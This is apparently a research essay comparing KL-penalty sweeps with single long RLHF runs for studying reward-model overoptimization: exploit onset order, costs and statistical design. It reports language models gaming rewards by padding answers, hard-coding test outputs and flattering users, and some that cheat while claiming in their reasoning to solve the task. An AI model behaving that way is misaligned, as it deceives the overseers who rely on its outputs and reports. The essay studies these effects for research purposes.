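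The lightest penalty in the sweep, β = 0.002, gave the highest peak gold rating, 1,122 Elo points, at a smoothed KL value of 0.89. Among the checkpoints with recorded KL, the heaviest penalty, β = 0.1, peaked at 357 points, at a KL value of 0.06. Comparing the two runs at the same KL distance would require using the early part of the lightly penalised run, where KL values are small and smoothing can distort them most. The gold rating also generally improved as β fell, so the sweep doesn't reach the overoptimized region, where the comparison would be most informative.

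## Can the two methods list exploits in a different order?

The two methods can reveal different exploits of the same reward model, and in a different order. In the four-response example, a sweep mostly reveals templates, while a long run of any realistic length reveals only padding.

### What counts as an onset

Exploits are ordered by onset, so their order can depend on the share of responses that counts as an onset. In the example, the reference policy gives padded answers 1% of the time and templates 0.01% of the time. The table shows where each exploit first passes a threshold among the tilted policies, which are the policies that finished sweep runs would reach.

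| Threshold | Padded answers pass it at | Templates pass it at | Order as β falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of responses | β = 1.32 | β = 0.68 | Padding, then templates |
| 4% of responses | β = 0.53 | β = 0.60 | Templates, then padding |
| 5% of responses | never | β = 0.57 | Templates only |
| Twice the starting share | β = 1.32 | β = 5.4 | Templates, then padding |

The share of padded answers peaks at about 4.2%, near β = 0.47, and then shrinks as templates become more common. Padding is therefore the first exploit detected at thresholds between 1% and 3.7%, the second between 3.7% and 4.2%, and undetected above that. The share exceeds 4% only between β = 0.53 and β = 0.43, so a sweep that skips from 0.6 to 0.4 would miss padding at a 4% threshold.

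The pattern in the last row is general. At any β, tilting multiplies the share of a higher-scoring exploit by a larger factor than that of a lower-scoring one. So if onset is defined as reaching a given multiple of the starting share, an ideal sweep always lists exploits in order of proxy reward, however rare they were at the start.

In real experiments, the order can be less sensitive to the threshold. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a language model as the judge, and added a bonus for one planted bias in each run. They dated the onset to the first step where two measurements both passed their thresholds: the gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the exploit's share among the highest-scoring responses. Across 12 pairs of thresholds,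 the onset moved by as little as 4 steps in one run and as much as 142 in another, but the order within each of the two datasets stayed the same.

A first crossing may also be temporary. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) found that, across a range of reinforcement learning experiments, reward hacking emerged gradually in 67% of cases, suddenly in 24% and intermittently in 9%. The intermittent pattern was most common with PPO, at 14%.

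### Steps, KL distance, proxy reward or 1/β

The choice of axis changes how far apart onsets appear. Among the tilted policies in the example, templates pass 5% at a KL distance of 0.62 nats and 50% at 4.3 nats. Between those two points, KL distance grows sevenfold and proxy reward triples, but 1/β grows by only half, from 1.74 to 2.64, so the takeover looks more abrupt when plotted against 1/β than against either of the other two.

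In an ideal sweep, KL distance, proxy reward and 1/β all increase together, so exploits appear in the same order on all three axes. The order can depend on the axis when the onsets come from different runs. Suppose one run starts padding its answers at step 200, at a KL distance of 8 nats, and a slower run starts flattering the user at step 300, at 5 nats. Padding comes first by step, but flattery comes first by KL distance.

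Only KL distance and proxy reward are useful for comparing the two methods, because β is constant during a single run and training step is not a meaningful axis for a sweep of finished runs. These two measures can put exploits in different orders, because the penalised runs of Gao and colleagues had a higher proxy reward than unpenalised runs at the same KL distance.

### The example under the ordinary gradient

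Under the ordinary policy gradient, a logit changes at a rate equal to probability times advantage. At the start of an unpenalised run, the logit for padded answers rises at a rate of 0.0099 and the logit for templates at 0.00038. Templates have almost four times the advantage, but padded answers are 100 times as common, so their logit rises 26 times as fast.

Starting speeds alone don't determine onsets, but in this simple case the equations have an exact solution. Let w(y) = exp(θ(y)) be the weight of response y before rescaling, with w(y) = π_ref(y) at the start. The speed law then gives

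1/w(y) = 1/π_ref(y) − τ · r(y) + c(τ)

where c(τ) is the same for every response, and τ is a clock that advances by 1 divided by the sum of the weights for each unit of training time. From this we can work out when a rare, high-scoring response b catches up with a more common response a:

ordinary gradient: τ = [ 1/π_ref(b) − 1/π_ref(a) ] / [ r(b) − r(a) ]

tilted policies: 1/β = [ log 1/π_ref(b) − log 1/π_ref(a) ] / [ r(b) − r(a) ]

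The formulas differ only in the logarithm, which reduces the effect of rarity. With the logarithm, the product of tilt and reward must be 4.6 higher for a response that is 100 times rarer to catch up. Under the ordinary gradient, the delay is proportional to rarity, so the same response is delayed 100 times as long.

| Event | Tilt (1/β) among tilted policies | Clock τ under the ordinary gradient |
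|---|---|---|
| Templates overtake padded answers | 1.6 | 3,536 |
| Templates overtake good answers | 2.5 | 3,332 |
| Padded answers overtake good answers | 15 | 475 |

Among the tilted policies, templates take over long before padded answers could overtake good ones, but in the single long run, padded answers overtake good ones while templates still make up 0.007% of responses.

Converting the clock back to training time requires numerical integration. Good answers take over first, while padded answers fall to about 0.1%. Padded answers then pass 5% after about 5,100 units of training time and 50% about 60 units later. Templates don't pass 5% until about 980,000 units. At a 5% threshold, a complete trajectory therefore lists padding and then templates. A run of any realistic length lists only padding, and the sweep lists only templates.

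KL distance is a poor axis for this run. Padding passes 5% of responses at 1.55 nats, but the run had passed that distance much earlier, when about 0.2% of responses were padded. KL distance rose slightly after that, then fell because padded answers were returning towards their share under the reference policy.

Adding a KL penalty to the long run doesn't remove the disagreement. By a rough calculation, in a long run at β = 0.5, padded answers pass 4% within about 200 units, and templates pass it only after well over 1,000. In finished sweep runs, the order is reversed: as β is lowered, templates pass 4% at β = 0.60 and padding at β = 0.53. The long run still ends at the same policy as the sweep run at β = 0.5.

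The two methods can disagree on the order only if the rarer exploit scores higher. If one exploit is both more common and higher-scoring than another, it keeps the larger share under both formulas and passes any given share first. The example gives each response its own free logit, unlike a real network, so it shows that the order can differ but not how often it does.

### Exploits that never turn up in a batch

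In real training, a rare exploit also has to turn up in a batch. At the start, only about one in 20 batches of 512 responses contains a template. In the unpenalised run, templates then become rarer as good answers replace them, falling to about 1 in 150,000 responses, or one in roughly 300 batches. The run at β = 0.5 never concentrates so heavily on one answer. During its long plateau, templates make up about 0.018% of responses and appear in about one batch in 11.

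A practical sweep samples in the same way, so it can also miss rare exploits. Suppose the example also had a response with a proxy reward of 8 that the reference policy gives once in 10 million times. This response would make up about a quarter of the tilted policy at β = 0.5, but a run of 2,000 batches has only about a 10% chance of sampling it at its starting probability. If the run never samples it, the policy settles where it would have settled without it. The two methods therefore differ most when the trajectory is compared with the true optima, and real sweeps probably fall somewhere between the two.

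Rare exploits are also hard to measure. A researcher who samples 1,000 responses at each checkpoint can't tell when an exploit's rate first reaches 0.01%. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a method for estimating such low rates. The researchers train a copy of the model on exploits, have it write reasoning that leads towards them, and give that reasoning to the original model to continue. They then correct statistically for how unlikely the original model was to begin that way. Early in training, the method still underestimated the true rate by orders of magnitude.

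### What an early exploit does to later ones

A sweep shows which exploit dominates at each β, because every run starts afresh. In a trajectory, each checkpoint inherits the learned behavior of the one before, so an early exploit may persist or hinder a later one.

In the example, if we remove padded answers and add their 1% to the plain ones, templates pass 5% after about 295,000 units of training time instead of 980,000. Padding causes this delay because a policy that gives almost nothing but padded answers hardly ever gives a template. The same change barely affects the sweep, where the template's onset stays close to β = 0.57.

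*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) shows something similar with a learned reward model, on arithmetic puzzles where a language model has to combine several numbers to reach a target, such as 24. With PPO and no KL penalty, accuracy quickly fell to zero while many wrong answers earned high scores. Late in training, the model tended to repeat some wrong answers with only moderate to high scores, even though other wrong answers scored higher. This looks like persistence, but without a matching set of finished penalised runs, it isn't clear that a sweep would have ended on different answers.

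An early exploit can also make others more common. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a single word. Rewarding "Tuesday" raised the share of stories with "iron" by 20 percentage points and the share with "seven" by 12, apparently because the model switched to a different kind of story to fit the word in. Rewarding "copper" had almost no side effects. If a reward model also overrated "iron", a run that had first learned to use "Tuesday" would already have "iron" in a much larger share of its stories.

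### What determines the onset of a single exploit?

An exploit's starting frequency could affect its place in the order. Prime Intellect ran a separate experiment for each hidden word and recorded how long the word took to appear in half of the stories.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half of stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
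| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Just under half (47.7%) at step 100 |

Prime Intellect describes the relation as logarithmic above 1%. Over the whole range, the table looks more like the result of the ordinary gradient, with a delay that grows with 1/π_ref. A straight line in 1/π_ref through "forgotten" and "midnight" predicts 38, 53 and 95 steps for the three rarest words. A line in log 1/π_ref through the same two points predicts 23, 25 and 28, which is far too early. This evidence is weak because the three smallest shares match one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so chance could have changed them a lot.

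When the researchers rewarded several words in one run, the words most associated with forests were the first to increase sharply in frequency. This order doesn't distinguish a trajectory from a sweep. If the words earned equal bonuses, tilting the original policy toward higher reward would leave their relative frequencies unchanged, so the most common word would come first under both methods.

How often a policy cheats before training isn't enough to predict onset when other parts of the training recipe vary. In Deng and colleagues' coding runs, which covered 33 recipes, a policy that cheated more often before training sometimes took longer to reach the point where half of its responses were cheats. With the same starting policy, changing the learning rate, the order of the prompts or the number of responses sampled per prompt substantially changed when onset occurred. Sampling more responses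 could make it earlier, presumably because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare cheat that training can reinforce.

In one of the two sets of problems, the prompts showed a few example tests, and a program could earn full reward by passing only those. At the start, ordinary faulty programs that happened to pass were fairly common, and programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer. Hard-coding eventually dominated, so ranking the exploits by starting frequency would have given the wrong order.

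These rewards come from automated tests, not a learned reward model. A program earns a small reward for compiling and a much larger one for passing either the real tests or the weaker check that the loophole exposes. Because the reward is close to all or nothing, these runs can't show a policy moving from moderately overrated responses to highly overrated ones. Deng and colleagues used two KL coefficients, 0.001 and 0.01, but didn't report onsets separately for each. Two values would also make a very short sweep.

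Wang and colleagues found that another influence in their runs with planted biases was whether the exploit tended to accompany good work. They measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps. The ratio is above 1 if responses with the exploit succeed more often than those without it.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Favoured words | 1.09 | 116 |
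| Following instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Polite, reassuring closings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Favoured words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Exploits that correlated with success appeared earlier, probably because training reinforced them along with the good work. Two other combinations, polite closings in instruction following and fixed formats in health answers, never became common during training. The researchers suspect those behaviours were too rare.

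The onset also depended on the size of the bonus. For favoured words in health answers, it came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. Polite closings, with a bonus of 0.5, began at step 68. Favoured words therefore began 23 steps later than polite closings at the same bonus, but only 2 steps later when their bonus was doubled. This order comes from comparing steps across separate runs, each with only one planted bias, so it doesn't show what one policy would do if both exploits were available.

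### Several exploits, but only one method at a time

No published study appears to use the same reward model to compare the order in which exploits appear during one long run with their order across finished runs at many values of β. The closest studies follow several exploits with one method, or one exploit under several penalties.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tracked three kinds of sycophancy during reinforcement learning. In a 52-billion-parameter assistant, biased feedback and a tendency to change answers to suit the user both increased, while repeating the user's mistakes showed no clear trend. A trajectory like this can show which exploits grow during training, but it can't show what a sweep would have found, because it doesn't vary the KL coefficient β.

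The optimization method can even affect whether an exploit becomes more or less common. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), reinforcement learning slightly increased sycophantic feedback, while best-of-n sampling with the same reward model clearly reduced it as n grew. Best-of-n sampling has no training path, so this is some evidence that the path adds exploits that the reward model doesn't favour overall. However, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling may have reached different KL distances, and an exploit can become less common at first and more common later.

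Among studies that sweep the KL coefficient, *ODIN* (2024) reports that a larger coefficient curbs the growth of response length but also lowers the win rate. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) is more useful for comparing the two methods. It trained PPO policies roughly to convergence at many KL coefficients and described several exploits: summaries that were too short or too long, depending on what the reward model measured, and assistants that overused formulaic answers. It used a sweep partly because a policy partway through training may earn less reward than is possible at its KL distance. The same concern applies to exploits, since some of the missing reward may come from exploits the policy hasn't learned yet.

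A KL penalty can also change the form an exploit takes. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes coding runs in which models learned to cheat both with and without a penalty. With the penalty, they cheated while writing in their reasoning that they were solving the problem. A researcher would see a difference between the two settings only by counting cheating with honest reasoning and cheating with dishonest reasoning as separate exploits. Whether two charts agree on the order therefore depends partly on how finely the researcher divides the exploits.

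Some habits that look like exploits of the reward model come from the training loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports repetitive text at around steps 50 to 150 and growing length at around steps 100 to 200. It attributes the repetition to a reward for surface features combined with a weak KL penalty, but the growing length to a loss that averages over tokens and so favours long correct answers. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports the same growth in length even on easy questions that the model had answered perfectly at its first attempt. The true optima for the reward would not include this habit, but a practical sweep trained with the same loss might well include it at every β.

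Removing one exploit can also bring out another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to the reward when training a 3-billion-parameter model. Responses became shorter, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open questions, neither of which happened without the penalty. A list of exploits from either method therefore holds only for the exact reward used to produce it. The result isn't evidence of memory within a run, because the penalty changed the reward and with it every tilted policy.

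Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw this even more clearly with a reward model that judges each step of a mathematical solution. When the reward included the fraction of correct steps, the policy split simple operations into many tiny steps. When another formula divided the reward by the number of steps, the policy put the whole solution into one step. These are opposite exploits of the same reward model, and neither comes before the other in any one run.

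Without direct comparisons, general claims about the order of exploits go beyond the evidence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an escalation as optimisation intensifies, from surface features such as length and flattery, through fabricated reasoning, to manipulating the judge and tampering with tests. This is plausible, since surface features are usually common in the reference policy and tampering is rare. But "intensifies" could mean more training steps or a smaller β, and in the four-response example those give different orders. The survey also draws on different models, tasks and rewards, so its sequence is a way of organising the findings, and no one has measured it in a single run.

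## What does each method cost, and can one run stand in for many?

With eight coefficients and runs of equal length, a sweep uses eight times the training compute of a checkpoint trajectory. The actual difference can be much smaller or larger, depending on how long each run must last and who scores the responses.

### The cost formula

Both methods pay for training and for gold scores:

sweep = coefficients × seeds × ( steps per run × price per step + prompts × price per judgement )

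trajectory = seeds × ( steps in the long run × price per step + checkpoints × prompts × price per judgement ) + storage

A seed fixes a run's random choices, so using two seeds means running the same training twice. Storage is a minor expense. A model with 6.7 billion parameters takes about 27 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, so 50 checkpoints take about 1.3 terabytes. Saving only the sampled answers takes far less space, but without the checkpoints nobody can sample more later, for instance to measure a rare exploit.

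Stiennon and colleagues report that one training run of their 6.7-billion-parameter summariser took about 320 GPU-days. At that rate, running eight coefficients with one seed each would take about 2,560 GPU-days, or seven years on a single GPU, and using three seeds each would take 21 years. The policies they list for their actual sweep had 1.3 billion parameters. If training compute is proportional to model size, each of those runs took roughly 60 GPU-days.

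A 2026 study by Deng and colleagues used far less compute, about 49 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips for an average run of their 4-billion-parameter model. A sweep of eight such runs would take 392 GPU-hours, or about 16 GPU-days. But these runs trained only a small set of added weights, used GRPO, which needs no value network, and got their reward from automated tests. They also sampled about 59,000 responses each, averaged over both model sizes in the study, whereas the summariser sampled a million and needed a reward model and a value network, each as large as the policy. PPO against a learned reward model would therefore probably take much more than 49 GPU-hours at the same model size.

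### When scoring costs more than training

If the gold standard is another reward model, each judgement takes one pass through a network, and most of the compute goes to training. With human judges, evaluation can be more expensive than training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared policies on 1,024 prompts with three labellers each, or 3,072 judgements per comparison. With 1,024 prompts, the win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The extra labellers help somewhat. In the later summarisation project, taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

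Suppose a GPU-hour costs $2 and a judgement costs 50 cents (both prices are invented). Scoring one policy on this scale then costs $1,536. The table compares a sweep of eight coefficients with two trajectories, one with 20 scored checkpoints and one with eight, all with one seed.

| Size of each run | Sweep, 8 policies | Trajectory, 20 checkpoints | Trajectory, 8 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 GPU-days | $135,000 | $46,000 | $28,000 |
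| 49 GPU-hours | $13,100 | $30,800 | $12,400 |

For the small runs, the trajectory with 20 checkpoints costs more than twice as much as the sweep, because nearly all the money goes to the judges. With eight checkpoints, the two methods cost almost the same. The usual argument that a trajectory is cheap therefore depends on training being the expensive part.

Even then, a trajectory makes it easier to choose which points to judge. Proxy reward and KL distance take little compute to measure, so a researcher can record them at every checkpoint and send only a few checkpoints to the judges, with more of them near the suspected peak. In a sweep, the researcher has to choose the values of β before knowing where the points will fall.

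### Lighter penalties need longer runs

The formula for the sweep assumes every run has the same length, which is often wrong. In the ideal training described earlier, a run comes within 5% of its final tilt at time 3/β. Suppose a sweep has eight coefficients, halving from 1 down to 1/128, and every run stops at time 3.

| β | Tilt at convergence | Tilt at time 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.55 |
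| 1/8 | 8 | 2.50 |
| 1/32 | 32 | 2.86 |
| 1/128 | 128 | 2.97 |

The runs with the four lightest penalties all end at tilts between 2.7 and 3.0, so their policies are nearly the same. On a chart against β, it would look as if reducing the penalty further hardly matters. Giving every run the same budget can therefore hide the part of the curve where overoptimization is worst.

If each of the eight runs gets the time it needs, the sweep takes 765 units of training time, half of it for the run with the lightest penalty. A single unpenalised run reaches a tilt of 128 at time 128, so the sweep takes about six times as much training time as the trajectory. Adding runs with heavier penalties would take almost no extra time, but adding one with half the smallest β would double the total. If the researcher gives all eight runs the longest budget to be safe, the sweep takes 24 times as much time as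 the trajectory.

Real runs may need even longer than 3/β, because rare, high-scoring responses spread so slowly under the ordinary gradient.

### Lowering β in stages

One way to save compute is to start a single run with a high KL coefficient β, train until the policy converges, save it, then lower β and continue training. If every stage converges, each saved policy is the tilted policy for its β, as in a sweep.

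In ideal training, a stage that halves β takes only about a fifth less time than a fresh run. It starts almost halfway to its new tilt but still needs about 2.35/β of training time instead of 3/β. Stages save more time when the β values are closely spaced. Lowering β by a tenth takes a little over a third of the time of a fresh run. Stages must also run one after another, whereas a laboratory with enough GPUs can train all the policies of a sweep at once.

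The larger drawback of a staged run is that its stages aren't independent, because an early exploit can affect later ones, as in an ordinary trajectory. On the summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues also got better results from a staged run than from a fixed β, so it can't simply replace a sweep there.

### Steering towards a chosen KL distance

Ziegler and colleagues had a different problem with fixed coefficients. Runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL distances, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target distance and let a controller adjust β at each update:

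e = ( KL − target ) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × ( 1 + 0.1 · e )

Each update changes β by at most 2%, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates. The KL targets were 10 nats for a model that wrote cheerful continuations of stories and 6 nats for one that wrote vivid descriptions.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, explain why this works. The coefficient β behaves like a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that keeps rising for as long as the policy exceeds a limit. If both the policy and β settle, the policy is the tilted policy for the final β. The controller thus leads to the same family of policies as a sweep, but the researcher picks them by distance, which is useful because coefficients are a poor guide to distance, as the summarisation sweep showed.

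The controller avoids trial runs and makes seeds comparable, but each point still needs its own run. Raising the target in steps during one run would avoid the separate runs, but it amounts to lowering β in stages and has the same drawback. KL distance can also hold steady at the target long before the policy has settled, since one behaviour can replace another at the same distance. β is a better sign of whether the policy has settled, because the controller has to keep raising it to hold the KL distance at the target while a high-scoring exploit is still spreading.

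Lambert reports that recipes with a KL penalty have since returned to a small fixed β. TRL, a widely used open-source library for this kind of training, has removed its adaptive controller, so researchers who want one may have to write their own.

### Mixing two models at decoding time

The tilted policies are so closely related that any one of them, together with the reference policy, determines all the others. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove that

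π_{β/λ}(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · [ π_β(y) / π_ref(y) ]^λ

Setting λ to 2 gives the policy for half the original β, and setting it to 0.5 gives the policy for twice that β. In the four-response example, templates make up 0.4% of responses at β = 1, about 40 times their starting share. Squaring the ratio of each response's share to its starting share, then rescaling so the new shares total 100%, gives 11% templates, which is the correct share at β = 0.5. In principle, one finished run is enough to work out the whole sweep, including exploits that are still rare in that run's output.

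The exact formula requires a sum over every possible response, so Liu and colleagues apply it one token at a time. At each position, the sampler adds λ times the trained model's next-token logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's. This needs no further training but doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Gold scoring takes the same resources as before.

They tested the method on Reddit summaries with a model trained at β = 0.1. They used values of λ from 0.5 to 10 to imitate coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01, and also trained a separate model at each coefficient. A large language model judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixed and retrained models had similar win rates, even at λ above 1, where the method extrapolates beyond the trained model. In a simpler test that rewarded summaries of a certain length, the two kinds of model also produced summaries with similar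 length distributions.

That is encouraging for anyone choosing a coefficient, but two policies with similar win rates may still use different exploits. Mixing token by token can miss an exploit whose first token looks ordinary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that responses start with A or B equally often. Those starting with A always score 1. Those starting with B score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 4. At β = 1, the high-scoring response makes up 13% of the tilted policy. At β = 1/3 its true share is 99%, but mixing with λ = 3 gives only 15%. The trained model is more likely to start with A than B, and mixing makes A even more likely without accounting for what can follow B.

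Extrapolation also magnifies training errors. If a response's log-probability is too high, λ = 10 multiplies the error by ten before rescaling. Liu and colleagues saw output lose coherence at high λ. One model, trained to turn lists of arguments into prose, began copying the arguments word for word at λ = 5 and produced garbled text. They interpret the copying as reward hacking, and it may be, but without a model retrained at the same β, it is hard to tell whether the model was exploiting the reward model or the mixing caused the copying.

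Values of λ below 1 are safer, since they only move the policy back towards the reference. That suggests training at the smallest β of interest and mixing to approximate the larger ones. This would save about half the compute of the sweep with scaled budgets, because the run at the smallest β uses the other half. That run has to finish, since mixing a mid-run checkpoint with the reference policy doesn't produce a tilted policy. Liu and colleagues suggest using the mixtures only to find promising coefficients, then retraining at those.

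### Reweighting samples from the reference policy

It is even possible to estimate points on the sweep without training a policy at all. The researcher samples many responses from the reference policy, scores them, and gives each one a weight of exp(r/β). The estimated gold reward of the tilted policy is then

Σ exp( r_i/β ) · g_i / Σ exp( r_i/β )

where r_i and g_i are the proxy and gold rewards of response i. The same samples serve for every β, and the same weights give the share of each exploit. Since no training takes place, learning rates, clipping and the order of exploits in a run can't distort the result.

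Ziegler and colleagues used this method to check PPO. With a 124-million-parameter model, a known reward for positive sentiment and 24-token continuations, they estimated the highest reward possible at a range of KL distances. After two million episodes, the length of their main runs, PPO was still well short of the estimated optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. This is rare direct evidence that penalised runs approach the tilted policies, and that a run of ordinary length can stop too early.

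The method fails at larger distances because the reference policy almost never produces the responses that matter. The number of samples needed per prompt grows roughly as the exponential of the KL distance. Three of the policies in the summarisation sweep would need about 45 samples at 3.8 nats, 12,000 at 9.4 and 180 million at 19. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. Stiennon and colleagues reached only 5.2 nats with n = 512.

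The failure can also be hard to notice. In the four-response example, a sample of 1,000 responses has about a 10% chance of containing a template. The estimated gold reward at β = 0.5 is 0.64 if the sample has no template and −0.83 if it has one, while the true value is 0.35. A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w are the weights. It is about 440 without the template and 3 with it, so the check looks reassuring when the sample has missed the exploit.

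A partial remedy is to sample from a trained policy closer to the target and correct the weights for that policy's known probabilities. The weights then have to make up for a smaller difference between the two policies, but responses that the trained policy has almost stopped giving will still be missing from the sample.

### One run that searches for the peak

Researchers often want to find only the point where gold reward peaks. Moskovitz and colleagues call the proxy reward at that point the proxy point and developed a way to look for it within one run. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. They used two proxy rewards, one for overlap with the wording of a human reply and one for matching its intent. The gold reward was an average of other automatic measures of wording and diversity.

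Their first method still needs many runs. They trained policies on each reward without a KL penalty, scored them throughout training, and fitted a surface to predict gold reward from the two proxy rewards. A second stage of training then held the two proxy rewards at their best pair of values while keeping KL distance as small as possible.

The single-run version replaces the surface with the Nelder–Mead search method. It keeps three candidate pairs of target values, trains the policy to reach each pair, and measures the gold reward there. It then replaces the worst pair with a new guess on the other side of the better two, and repeats. This run took 256,000 steps and about 20 hours on one A100. The ordinary approach took eleven runs, ten for tuning and one final, each with 128,000 steps and lasting eight to ten hours. The search used less than a fifth of the steps, and its final policy performed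 well.

The search saves this much because it doesn't trace the full curve. It spends little time far past the peak, where exploits are most visible, and it moves the policy back and forth, so the order in which exploits appear means little. It also needs gold scores during training, which would be awkward with human judges. Moskovitz and colleagues add that the range of workable targets was small in their task, so the search had a moderate chance of starting near a good answer. One of their runs settled on a local peak.

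The search also assumes that proxy reward is enough to determine gold reward, however the policy got there, because it reuses an old gold score when it returns to a pair of targets within 5% of an earlier one. This assumption bears directly on whether a trajectory can replace a sweep, and the penalty experiment of Gao and colleagues showed that it doesn't always hold. The first method may stop too early for the same reason, since it finds a threshold in unpenalised runs and applies it to policies that stay close to the reference. In this task the error was probably modest, since raising both thresholds by 10% made the results worse.

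*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the first method with a language model as the reward model. It repeats the unpenalised training several times and takes the most conservative proxy point. This is a sensible precaution for training a good policy, but it gives up the compute savings of a single run.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

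Results from small runs might also predict those of larger ones. Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to predict when cheating takes over. It is trained on a few completed runs and then simulates others on an ordinary processor. Their full collection of 325 runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours, enough for about 184 runs of the 4-billion-parameter model, or 23 sweeps of eight coefficients.

A single application needs much less compute. The main predictions for the larger model used ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which took about 133 GPU-hours in total. Excluding the compute needed to sample the larger model's behaviour before training, the simulator uses less compute than real runs when a researcher wants to compare three or more training recipes.

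The simulator can't yet stand in for a sweep, though. Deng and colleagues tested whether its predictions held for new model sizes, prompt orders, learning rates and numbers of responses per prompt, but not for new values of β. It also sorts responses into only three groups (correct, cheating and other), so it can estimate when cheating as a whole takes over, but not whether one exploit appears before another.

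## How can a researcher check whether the two charts agree?

Comparing the two methods directly wouldn't take a large experiment. Nobody has run the design proposed below as a whole, but each part follows published practice.

### One long run against a few finished runs

The researcher uses the same reference policy, reward model and PPO settings for every run, with the KL penalty in the reward. One run sets the KL coefficient β to 0 and continues until gold reward has fallen well below its peak, saving about 50 checkpoints. Four more runs each use a different fixed β and train until they converge, with end points on both sides of the peak. In the summarisation sweep of Stiennon and colleagues, multiplying β by about 0.7 roughly doubled the KL distance, so 0.1, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.035 are sensible first values for a reward model with a similar spread of scores.

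Every saved policy then answers the same 1,000 or so held-out prompts with the same decoding settings, and the same gold judge scores all the answers. The decoding settings are easy to overlook. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* sampled from the full distribution when training its policies, but otherwise sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Such a cut-off can keep a still-rare exploit out of the answers, and the average log-ratio over those answers no longer estimates the KL distance.

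The researcher compares each finished run with the long run twice, once at the same KL distance and once at the same proxy reward, interpolating between the long run's checkpoints. With invented numbers, the result might look like this.

| Policy | KL distance (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final policy of a sweep run | 20 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Long run at the same KL distance | 20 | 1.4 | 0.75 |
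| Long run at the same proxy reward | 28 | 1.6 | 0.68 |

The methods agree on gold reward at matched KL distance but disagree at matched proxy reward, as expected from Gao and colleagues' penalty experiment. Both policies here are past the peak in gold reward. If they were before it, the long run would still be gaining gold reward between 20 and 28 nats, so the disagreement would have the opposite sign. Averaging the disagreement over all four sweep runs could therefore cancel it out.

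Matching policies by KL distance is difficult when both come from finished runs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) defines the loss from using an imperfect reward model at equal KL distance. The researchers found that distance too hard to control, so they compared policies trained with identical settings instead. A long run avoids this problem because it usually has a checkpoint close to any distance the researcher needs.

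### Why fifty checkpoints are not fifty results

Neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all of their training. If chance pushes a run towards flattery at step 200, every later checkpoint inherits the effect.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that gold reward scatters by 0.05 around a smooth curve within a run, and that a run's whole curve typically lies 0.10 above or below the average of many runs. A researcher who treats 50 checkpoints from one run as independent calculates a standard error of 0.05/√50, or about 0.007. The real uncertainty about the average curve is 0.10, about 14 times as large. A sweep run that lies 0.05 below the fitted curve then seems to be seven standard errors away, although the curve from a second long run could easily fall below that sweep run. Training three more long runs would halve the uncertainty, but saving 200 more checkpoints from the same run would leave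 it at 0.10.

To put error bars on a curve, the researcher therefore draws whole runs at random with replacement, keeps each run's checkpoints together, refits the curve and repeats. With three runs there are only ten different draws, so the error bars will be too narrow, and plotting each run as its own line is more honest.

The sweep runs are independent of each other, but there are only four, and this design compares them all with the same long run. If that long run happened to do unusually well, all four sweep runs will look bad by comparison. Four matching results are therefore much weaker evidence than they seem.

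The number of repeats limits how well a test can distinguish a real difference from luck. If the method makes no difference, all 20 ways of dividing six runs into two groups of three are equally likely, so even the most extreme result has a 10% chance of arising by luck, counting both directions. With four runs in each group, there are 70 ways and the chance is 3%. A researcher who can do only eight runs would do better with four at β = 0 and four at one β past the peak than with one long run and seven values of β.

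### How many seeds do published studies use?

Huang and colleagues trained with four seeds at each of three model sizes, always with β = 0.05. At the smallest size, one billion parameters, two runs ended at KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. They earned a higher penalised reward than the others, but a GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had started running words together without spaces. A sweep with one run per coefficient could have included either kind of run at β = 0.05, and its chart would look quite different depending on which it included.

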